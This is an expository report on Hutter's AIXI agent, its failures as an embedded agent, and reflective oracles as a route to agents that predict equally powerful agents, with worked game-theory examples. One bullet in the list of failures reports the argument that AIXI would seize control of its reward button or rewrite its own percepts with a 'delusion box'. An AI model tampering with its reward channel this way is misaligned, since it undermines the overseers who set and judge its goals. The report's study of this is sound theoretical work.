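# Repairing AIXI or replacing it: reflective oracles, space-time embedded intelligence and logical induction

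## What is AIXI, and what does its definition leave out?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), his symbol for the agent's model of the world. The definition answers the narrow question of how an agent should act to collect as much reward as possible if it has unlimited computing power and knows nothing about its surroundings except that some program could generate them. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) explains that AIXI combines two older theories. AIXI plans using sequential decision theory, which gives the best course of action for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its world. Because it does not know these probabilities, it takes its predictions from the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

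AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter himself named this as its major drawback. It is mainly used as a yardstick, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on a formal measure of machine intelligence. But the definition has another drawback that more computing power would not fix. It places the agent outside the world, where it sends actions in through one channel and receives percepts through another. A real agent is part of the world, runs on hardware that the world can damage, and may meet other agents as capable as itself. Some researchers have tried to repair the definition to cover these cases, and others have built theories that drop part of it.

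### The interaction loop

At each time step *t*, the agent outputs an action and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

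The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, which game theorists would call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of the next action, given the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent and the environment affect each other only through actions and percepts.

This setting is harder than the usual one in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. The next percept may depend on the entire history, situations may never recur, and the environment may contain traps the agent can never leave. Leike still assumes finitely many actions and percepts and rewards between 0 and 1, mainly so that reward sums stay finite and a best policy exists.

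The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted. If the agent knew the true environment, it would only have to find the policy with the highest value, which is a planning problem. AIXI does not know the true environment, so it also has to learn which environment it is in while it plans.

### Environments as programs

Hutter's solution is to let the agent consider every environment that a program could generate. The programs run on a fixed universal Turing machine *U*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program *q* reads the agent's actions one by one and prints a percept after each. Before any evidence, *q* gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1/1024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and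 Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same weights in terms of coin flips. If coin flips choose the machine's input bits, the chance that the first ten spell out a particular 10-bit program is 1/1024. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight than complicated ones, but every program starts with some.

The agent learns by Bayes's rule. A deterministic program drops out when its output differs from what the agent saw, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. A program that describes a noisy environment usually loses weight gradually, and it loses more when it assigned a lower probability to the percepts that arrived.

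The weighted sum of all these hypotheses is the universal mixture, ξ. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as Solomonoff's distribution with actions added. A program may run forever without printing its next percept, so the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations can add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Formally, AIXI's hypothesis class is the set of all environments of this kind that are "lower semicomputable", a term explained below.

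### The formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *k* is the present time step, *m* is the last step of the agent's life, and *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that print exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub> when *U* runs them on the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>. Everything before step *k* has already happened, so a program that contradicts this past evidence adds nothing to the sum.

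The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. To its left, Σ and "max" alternate, a pattern that computer scientists call expectimax. Each Σ averages over the percepts that the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action given what has happened by that point. They have to alternate in order of time because the agent's later actions can depend on earlier percepts. The leftmost "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum, which the agent then takes.

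A toy case shows what the alternation does. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can pull a left lever, which gives a reward of 0.3 under either program, or a right lever, which gives nothing under the short program and 1 under the long one. With one step left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because 0.3 is more than the right lever's expected reward of 0.2. With two steps left, it pulls the right lever first. Pulling left twice would earn 0.6, while pulling right shows the agent which program is true. With probability 0.2 it is the long one, and the agent pulls right again for a total of 2. With probability 0.8 it is the short one, and the agent switches to the left lever for a total of 0.3. The expected total is 0.64. AIXI therefore explores without being told to when it has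 enough time left to use what it learns.

Shane Legg and Hutter later turned the same mixture into a measure of intelligence. A policy's score is the sum of its values in every environment in the class, each weighted by the simplicity of the environment. AIXI gets the top score by definition, since it is the policy that maximizes value under ξ, and Leike shows that this value is the same quantity as the score. No computable policy reaches the top score, but one that has memorized enough of AIXI's opening moves can come arbitrarily close.

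### What a positive prior weight buys

The guarantees for AIXI's predictions depend on one inequality, called dominance. If the true environment has prior weight *w*, the mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least *w* times the probability that the true environment assigns it. This holds because the mixture is a weighted sum that includes the true environment.

A predictor's log-loss on an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that event. Dominance implies that the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of the true environment by at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w*, where *w* is the mixture's weight on the true environment. For a weight of 1/1024, that is 10 bits. This limit applies to the total over the entire future, so after a million steps the average excess is at most 0.00001 bits per step.

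Leike gives a more concrete version for sequence prediction when the true environment is deterministic. Suppose the prediction is always the symbol to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the symbol that appeared had a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 1/1024, so at most ten predictions can be wrong.

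If the weight is zero, the logarithm is infinite and there is no bound. The assumption that the true environment has positive weight is called realizability. In game theory, where the environment includes other players, the corresponding property is called a "grain of truth". Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, the posterior probabilities can oscillate forever, and estimates of something as basic as an average can be arbitrarily bad.

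AIXI can still predict well when its mixture gives the true hypothesis zero weight. Leike considers a coin whose bias is an incomputable number. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's class has exactly that bias, but some come arbitrarily close, and the mixture's forecasts still become accurate on average over time. Demski and Garrabrant add that the loss bound holds relative to each hypothesis, true or false. For example, the mixture's predictions never do more than 10 bits worse than those of a hypothesis with weight 1/1024, whatever the world is like. AIXI's predictions therefore stay competitive with those of any computable predictor, even in a world that no program generates.

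Its actions have no such protection. The optimality results that Demski and Garrabrant cite for actions all assume realizability. Under that assumption, Leike proves that an agent of this type learns to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows, but even then it need not learn the value of actions it never takes. If the prior makes a harmless door look deadly, the agent avoids it and so never gets the evidence that would change its estimate.

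### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can print estimates of it that never fall and that converge to the true value. Solomonoff's mixture is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and, each time one of them finishes printing the string in question, add its weight to a running total. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's estimates converge to it but may move both up and down. In either case, one can stop the program at any time and take the current estimate, but without learning how close it is to the true value.

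The mixture is not computable in the ordinary sense. If it were, a program could compute the mixture's forecast for each next bit and print a bit to which the forecast gives a probability of at most one half. After *t* bits, the mixture's probability for the whole sequence would be at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. But the program is itself in the hypothesis class with some fixed weight *w*, so by dominance that probability can never fall below *w*. This is a contradiction, because 2<sup>−t</sup> is less than *w* for large enough *t*.

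AIXI is harder still, because it must compare the expected rewards of different actions under this mixture. Sources disagree on how much harder. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI limit-computable. Leike states in the abstract of his thesis that it is not, though the thesis's table of results gives a weaker lower bound, that AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem (telling whether a program ever stops). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say only that exact AIXI "may be" as hard as the level above limit-computable. Much of the difficulty comes from ties, because confirming that two actions are exactly equally good may take infinitely long, even though choosing between them is easy. An agent that settles for an action within some small ε of the best is limit-computable.

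AIXI's hypothesis class excludes a world in which its percepts are the choices of a second AIXI. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, this world is deterministic. A deterministic environment that is lower semicomputable must be fully computable, because the next percept can be found by waiting until the rising probability estimate for one of the possible percepts passes one half. The second AIXI's choices are not computable, so this world has zero prior weight, and the 10-bit guarantee has no counterpart here. The first AIXI might still predict the second one tolerably well in practice, but the theorems above don't imply that it would.

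### Outside the world and inside it

Leike calls the arrangement of agent, environment and two channels the dualistic model. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, but often false for agents in the real world, because the environment contains and computes them. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of that world, and her own decisions are part of it.

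Alexei is a dualistic agent, like AIXI, and Emmy is an embedded one. Demski and Garrabrant say that embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. These four characteristics are closely connected. For instance, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts.

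Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational action only by making the agent much bigger than the world it has to deal with. They don't mind a theory nobody can run, provided it helps in understanding things that people can run. The existing approximations do little to answer their objection. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules. That is a real result, but in these games the player is outside the board.

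An embedded agent also faces the question of how to evaluate its own actions, which hardly arises for an agent separate from its environment. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause, while evidential decision theory ranks them by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. The two theories disagree when, for example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate, but it is excellent evidence that the copy will. AIXI treats its action as an input to each candidate program, and its choice of input never changes the programs' relative weights. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly describe its mixture as "explicitly causal".

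### The failures

At least seven defects follow from the way the definition is set up.

- No hypothesis contains an equal. A world with a second AIXI in it has prior weight zero; reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, are an attempt to change that.
- The agent's own computation has no place in the world. Each hypothesis describes how percepts arise from actions, and none describes the process that produces the actions.
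- The definition does not represent death or alteration. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, it takes the policy as fixed, so that no event in the environment can overwrite it.
- The agent can seize its rewards at the input. Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI would try to take control of the button that delivers its reward, while Hutter thought such self-drugging unlikely because it would probably end in death and a small long-run reward; a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own percepts, makes the question precise.
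- AIXI assumes unlimited computation. It weighs every program and plans through every possible future up to the end of its life.
- Logical facts are never uncertain. AIXI may not know which program it faces, but it knows everything that each program would print, whereas a person can have a program's full text in hand and no idea what it outputs.
- Results depend on the prior. A different universal machine changes the lengths of programs and hence their weights, and some choices, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal action; Leike's "dogmatic prior" can even hold it to an arbitrary policy.

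### Repair and replacement

In the framework behind AIXI, an agent sends actions and receives percepts through a fixed interface. It makes predictions with a Bayesian mixture over environments and chooses actions to maximize expected reward.

From here on, a repair means a change to AIXI that keeps all three parts, such as enlarging the hypothesis class, reweighting the prior or giving the agent a stronger kind of computer. A replacement is a theory that gives up at least one of the three. This distinction is the report's own, and it doesn't measure how radical a proposal seems or how much of Hutter's mathematics it reuses. Wyeth and Hutter observe, for example, that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring depart drastically from the original model but still rely on its tools.

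The theories are divided this way because the seven failures do not all have the same origin. AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out agents equal to AIXI, and a better class might include them. The omission of AIXI's own computation seems to be a different kind of problem, because the interface between agent and environment keeps the agent's workings out of every hypothesis, so adding more hypotheses would not help.

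## How can a machine predict machines as powerful as itself?

AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out every world containing a second AIXI. The obvious repair is to add those worlds, but a hypothesis about one of them has to give probabilities for what the second agent will do, and two equally powerful machines that try to predict each other get stuck before either has learned anything. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how this happens in a very small game, then describes an imaginary device that avoids the problem.

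### Two programs that can read each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues make both players Turing machines with unlimited computing power and give each of them the other's source code. (Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about self-reference in programs, guarantees that two programs can have access to each other's code.)

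If two programs playing a game each take the natural approach of predicting the other by running its code, neither ever makes a choice. Player 1 runs player 2's code, which first runs player 1's code, which first runs player 2's, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what Westley will think Vizzini thinks.

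A cleverer method of prediction would not help. Both programs are deterministic, so player 1 definitely plays either heads or tails. Suppose it plays heads. If player 2 can predict that, it plays tails. If player 1 can predict that, it plays tails too, which contradicts the supposition. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. In a 1987 passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the economist Ken Binmore made the general point that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

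Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not in general let them predict each other. Each player could predict every ordinary program, but an opponent with a halting oracle is not an ordinary program, and the oracle cannot in general answer questions about it. AIXI has much the same limitation, because it is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class.

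Classical game theory avoids the contradiction with mixed strategies, which are policies that choose at random. If both players of Matching Pennies choose heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing its own policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But the theory treats players as special objects that whoever describes the game must list. In the physical world, as Fallenstein and colleagues put it, players are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. An agent that has to learn about its world from scratch doesn't get such a list, so the researchers wanted to keep the randomness without requiring one.

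### What a reflective oracle must answer

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a machine *T*, an input *x* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. The question is whether *T*, when it runs on *x*, outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The machine *T* may flip coins, and it may also consult the very oracle that has to answer the question. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the version of Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, it has to meet two conditions:

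- If *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *T* outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers 0.

In every other case the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every *p* below 0.3 and 0 for every *p* above 0.5. From 0.3 to 0.5, it may give either answer or choose at random. If the machine always produces an output, this range shrinks to a single point, where *p* equals the probability that the machine outputs 1.

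Each call to the oracle is a separate random draw, even when two machines submit the same query. So in Matching Pennies, a player can learn the odds of its opponent's choice without learning the choice itself.

A machine can also use these yes-or-no answers to measure a probability. It tries *p* = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate the probability to within about a thousandth. The machine never runs the other machine, so the two don't get stuck simulating each other. If the other machine sometimes fails to produce an output, the search still yields a number, because the oracle in effect divides the missing probability between the possible outputs. This turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which each possible output has one cutoff where the answers switch from 1 to 0, and the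 cutoffs sum to one. With this definition, the oracle also works for machines with more than two possible outputs, such as agents with many actions.

### The liar machine

An oracle that answers questions about the machines that use it can lead to a paradox. Let *T* be a machine that asks the oracle whether *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer to this question, that answer would be wrong.

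Suppose instead that it answers 1 with probability *q*. Then *T* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were more than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so *q* would be 1 and *T* would never output 1. If 1 − *q* were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so *q* would be 0 and *T* would always output 1. Both cases contradict themselves, which leaves *q* = 1/2. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the query falls exactly on the threshold, and the oracle may randomize there. Every reflective oracle has to answer this query with a fair coin flip. (Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, treats liar sentences in a similar way.)

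For other machines, the oracle's coin may be biased. If the liar's query uses a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, then by the same reasoning the liar must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

If a machine copies the oracle's answer about itself instead of reversing it, there are several consistent solutions. With a threshold of 1/2, the oracle can always answer 1, since the machine then always outputs 1 and the answer is correct. The oracle can also always answer 0, or flip a fair coin.

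### Acting on a single query

Fallenstein and colleagues model an agent that has to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. They take as given a world program, a machine that takes an action, simulates what follows from it and returns the outcome. For a robot, the program would work out what happens if its decision-making part outputs 0, and what happens if it outputs 1. Using this program to compare actions makes the agent a causal decision theorist. The program already includes any uncertainty the agent has about its world. The agent also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1.

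It could compare the actions by running the world program many times and averaging the results. But the world may contain other agents that are doing the same, and then the programs loop again. Instead, the agent writes down a machine *E* without running it. If someone did run *E*, it would simulate both actions and output 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the utilities of the two outcomes. Averaged over everything random in the world, this is more than 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, less than 1/2 if action 0 does, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and the answer is its action. This one call is the whole decision procedure.

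Suppose action 0 earns the agent $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 earns it $15, with a utility of 0.75. The formula gives (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, which is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then the better of them with action 2, and so on.

Several of these agents can share one world. Player 1's machine *E* runs a world program that contains player 2, and player 2 consults the oracle about a machine whose world program contains player 1. The recursion theorem allows this indirect self-reference. This doesn't create an infinite loop, because each agent halts as soon as it receives the oracle's answer.

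In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the other players' policies. The oracle's conditions impose the same requirement here, since its answer must be 1 if action 1 is strictly better and 0 if it is strictly worse, and can be anything if the two actions are equally good. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its conditions on the agents' queries. Conversely, they prove that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

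In source-code Matching Pennies, both agents therefore choose heads half the time, with the oracle supplying their random choices. Each agent's world program includes the other agent as ordinary code, so neither needs a list of players. The agents don't learn, since they already know the game and each other's code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, released the paper together with a second one. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes the second as building a version of AIXI on the same kind of oracle.

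### An uneven game

An oracle sometimes needs to randomize with unequal probabilities. Matching Pennies doesn't show this because its payoffs are symmetric, but the following variant does. It pays player 1 less for matching on tails than on heads. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

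Let heads be action 1, and let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose heads. Player 1 expects *y* from heads and (1 − *y*)/2 from tails, so its machine *E*<sub>1</sub> outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{y-\frac{1-y}{2}+1}{2}=\frac{3y+1}{4}$$

Player 2 expects 1 − *x* from heads and *x* from tails, so its machine *E*<sub>2</sub> outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{(1-x)-x+1}{2}=1-x$$

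If *y* were more than 1/3, the probability for *E*<sub>1</sub> would be above 1/2 and player 1 would always choose heads. The probability for *E*<sub>2</sub> would then be 0, so player 2 would never choose heads, and *y* would be 0. If *y* were less than 1/3, player 1 would always choose tails, player 2 would always choose heads, and *y* would be 1. So *y* has to be 1/3. Since player 2 then mixes its choices, the oracle must randomize on player 2's query, which it can do only if 1 − *x* = 1/2. Player 1 therefore chooses heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3.

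The formulas confirm this. With *y* = 1/3, *E*<sub>1</sub> outputs 1 with probability (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, and with *x* = 1/2, *E*<sub>2</sub> also outputs 1 with probability 1/2. Both queries are exactly at the threshold, but the oracle answers 1 to player 1's query half the time and to player 2's query a third of the time. The probability that *E*<sub>2</sub> outputs 1 can differ from the probability that the oracle answers 1 when player 2 asks about *E*<sub>2</sub>, because only the threshold rule connects them.

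Player 2 gains nothing by choosing heads a third of the time, because heads and tails are equally good for it. Textbook game theory has long had difficulty explaining why an indifferent player should pick exactly the odds that keep its opponent indifferent. With a reflective oracle, player 2 makes one query and acts on the answer, so the oracle sets the odds, and any other odds would make some of the oracle's answers false. Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to a condition that the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard call self-ratification. An action is self-ratifying if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is choosing that action. Against a good predictor in Matching Pennies, flipping a coin is self-ratifying, but choosing heads or choosing tails is not.

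### Why such an oracle exists

A little algebra is enough for one game, but a reflective oracle must answer correctly about all machines at once. Those machines may query it about one another in any combination.

For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the problem back into a game. The machines in the set may query the oracle only about one another, and each can consult it at most *B* times. Each query becomes a player. Action 0 gives this player a payoff of *p*, and action 1 gives it a payoff equal to the probability that the machine in the query outputs 1, so a player who maximizes its payoff gives the answer that the oracle should give. A machine may submit the same query several times and needs an independent answer each time, so every player also gets *B* copies. The copies play small games similar to Matching Pennies against *B* further players, which forces them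 to choose each action with the same probability as the original. Each query therefore has 2*B* + 1 players, and any method of finding Nash equilibria will find the oracle's answers.

The proof for all queries together begins with an arbitrary guess, which assigns every query a probability that the oracle answers 1 and every machine a probability that it outputs 1. A rule then defines what counts as a correction of this guess. The corrected answer to a query is 1 if the guessed output probability is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*. If they are equal, every probability from 0 to 1 counts as a correction. The rule corrects the output probabilities by looking one step of computation ahead. If a machine is about to flip a fair coin, the rule averages the probabilities guessed for the two states the machine could move into. If the machine is about to consult the oracle, the rule weights the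 two states by the guessed probability of each answer. A guess is a reflective oracle if it counts as a correction of itself.

Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions shows that such a guess exists. The liar machine illustrates why the proof needs the freedom at the threshold. If the guessed chance of the answer 1 is below 1/2, the liar outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected chance is 1. If the guess is above 1/2, the corrected chance is 0. On a graph of corrections against guesses, the curve jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and never touches the diagonal, where guess and correction are equal. Allowing every corrected value when the guess is exactly 1/2 fills the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

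The proof can also keep another oracle's answers to all queries outside a chosen set. Fallenstein and colleagues use this to prove their converse about Nash equilibria. They fix the answers that produce the desired equilibrium, and the theorem guarantees that suitable answers to the remaining queries exist.

### A search that settles down

The fixed-point argument doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues note that it relies on the axiom of choice, and it left open how uncomputable a reflective oracle has to be. In 2016 they showed that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates of the oracle's answer probabilities that converge to the right values.

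Their program puts all queries in a fixed order and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level *k* covers the first *k* queries and gives each an answer probability that is a multiple of 2<sup>−k</sup>. At level 2, for instance, each of the two queries has five possible values (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1), so there are 25 candidates.

To test a candidate, the program runs the machines in the candidate's queries for *k* steps and adds up the probabilities of the outputs they have produced. Some machines need more than *k* steps, some make a query that the candidate doesn't cover yet, and answer probabilities are known only up to a rounding error. In each case, the program counts the uncertain probability as no output. Its totals can therefore be too low, but never too high, for any oracle that the candidate approximates. If the totals already break one of the two conditions, the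 candidate doesn't approximate any reflective oracle, and the program rejects it.

If a candidate passes, the program looks for an extension at the next level, which covers one more query and changes the earlier answers by at most 2<sup>−(k+1)</sup>. If no extension passes, it backtracks and tries another candidate. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the program can revise its choice there only finitely often. It also can't run out of candidates, because rounding off the answers of a true reflective oracle gives an endless chain of candidates that all pass. The search therefore settles on one chain, whose limit is a reflective oracle. An observer can never be sure that it has settled, since a dead end at a much later level may still force a revision.

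Leike and colleagues call this proof constructive. The program is explicit, but the guarantee that it never runs out of candidates comes from the earlier fixed-point theorem. Wyeth and colleagues later extended the search to machines with more than two outputs, which requires extra tests to ensure that the cutoffs sum to one. The announcement *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* describes their work, which had not yet been peer reviewed at the time, as basically a journal version of the 2016 paper.

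### Why it is not a halting oracle

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of any program, but we can't rely on it to determine whether a program halts. We could build a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it stops, then ask the oracle whether this machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1. If the program runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may still answer 1. An answer of 0 would prove that the program runs forever, but the oracle never has to give that answer.

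Leike and colleagues show that no cleverer query would let a machine decide halting with every reflective oracle. Suppose some machine could use any reflective oracle to judge correctly, more than half the time, whether a program halts. If it used the limit-computable oracle, then asking that oracle whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 would give a definite, correct verdict on every program. With these verdicts, one could calculate any limit-computable number to a chosen precision. A new liar machine could therefore calculate the oracle's odds on the query about itself, to within 1/3, and do the opposite of what they indicate.

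Randomizing would not help against this liar. The original liar's output is random because it queries the oracle and gets a random answer. The new liar works out the odds of each answer without drawing one, so its output is definite. The oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and the liar would make that answer false, so no such machine exists.

The result does not rule out a reflective oracle that reveals which programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle can divide up a non-halting machine's probability in any way. Any probability distribution over sequences is therefore computable with the help of some reflective oracle, including a distribution that lists the answers to the halting problem. An oracle like that isn't limit-computable.

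### Which oracle, and who shares it?

Many different oracles satisfy the two conditions, and the outcome of a game can depend on which one the agents use. Suppose two agents each get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The formula gives *y* for player 1's machine and *x* for player 2's. Depending on the oracle, both agents always choose heads, both always choose tails, or both choose at random with equal odds. The first two outcomes earn each agent 1, while the random choice earns each only 1/2 on average. All three are equilibria, and the agents' code and payoffs are the same in each, so the oracle determines which one occurs.

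The agents also have to consult the same oracle. Suppose player 1 has an oracle that makes both players choose heads, and player 2 has one that makes both choose tails. Player 1's oracle gives correct answers about a player 2 who consults that same oracle, but the real player 2 consults a different one. So player 1 chooses heads, player 2 chooses tails, and they fail to match every time.

This limits what the 2015 result can be a foundation for. The result removes the list of players from game theory, but it doesn't explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium, which is also an open question in the classical theory. It settles this by assuming a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point", and they find it "hard to see how" one could justify assuming that all players use the same oracle.

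They offer partial replies. One is that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. Another is that an agent that models both itself and its surroundings can sensibly use one oracle for both. They expect their convergence results to hold in that case even if the surroundings never consult an oracle, as long as the agent's hypothesis class includes those surroundings. This seems right for a single agent, but it doesn't help two agents that different people built separately. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or subagents within one mind, might share an oracle. People from the same culture do often settle on the same convention, but sharing an oracle would require them to agree on the answers to infinitely many queries.

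In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes a rule for choosing among reflective oracles, which he developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The rule gives every machine a utility function and picks an oracle that is something like a Pareto optimum, where no machine could do better without another doing worse. In his example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the rule picks 1, so both always cooperate.

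*Cooperative Oracles* uses a layered version of Pareto optimality. Under the ordinary version every oracle would count as optimal, because for every machine with some utility function there is another with the opposite one. When the oracle settles the dilemma, only the two players' utilities count. A third machine that would gain from their defection is ignored because neither player's program refers to it. Garrabrant admits that this test of which computations depend on which is clunky.

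The rule helps only where the two conditions leave a choice. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, agents that maximize expected utility with the formula above defect under every reflective oracle, because defecting is strictly better whatever the other player does. Garrabrant also never developed the proposal beyond a sketch. He stopped the series of posts because a coauthor was trying to turn it into a formal paper. Some years later, a reader who couldn't find the paper asked about it, and Garrabrant replied that he did not intend to return to the subject.

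## What does AIXI gain from a reflective oracle, and what stays broken?

The agents in the previous section already know their game and each other's code, so they have nothing to learn. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor of MIRI combined the reflective oracle with AIXI's way of learning. Their agent, reflective AIXI, still predicts with a mixture of hypotheses and plans ahead for reward, but its hypotheses are the environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute.

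### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees what the others do, but doesn't know their policies. It starts with a prior over those policies, updates it by Bayes's rule and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, without agreeing on an equilibrium beforehand, the players eventually come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

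The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, which means roughly that the prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. This is hard to satisfy because the others are also Bayesian players, each following a best response to its own prior, and everyone else's prior has to include that best response. The players therefore need a class of policies that contains the best responses to priors over that class. Finding a large class of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

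One trivial solution to the grain of truth problem is a class that contains only the policies of a single Nash equilibrium, but this leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies doesn't work because it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many policies.

Leike and colleagues describe a small class of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Policy π<sub>t</sub> cooperates until step *t* or until the opponent defects, then defects for ever. Policy π<sub>∞</sub> never defects first. Suppose a patient player is sure that its opponent will start defecting at step 10. Its best response is π<sub>9</sub>, which starts defecting at step 9. A less patient player might start earlier, but its policy is still in the class. Once anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects for ever, so the best response is to defect too.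 The best response to any prior over this class is therefore in the class, and two Bayesian players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever from some step on.

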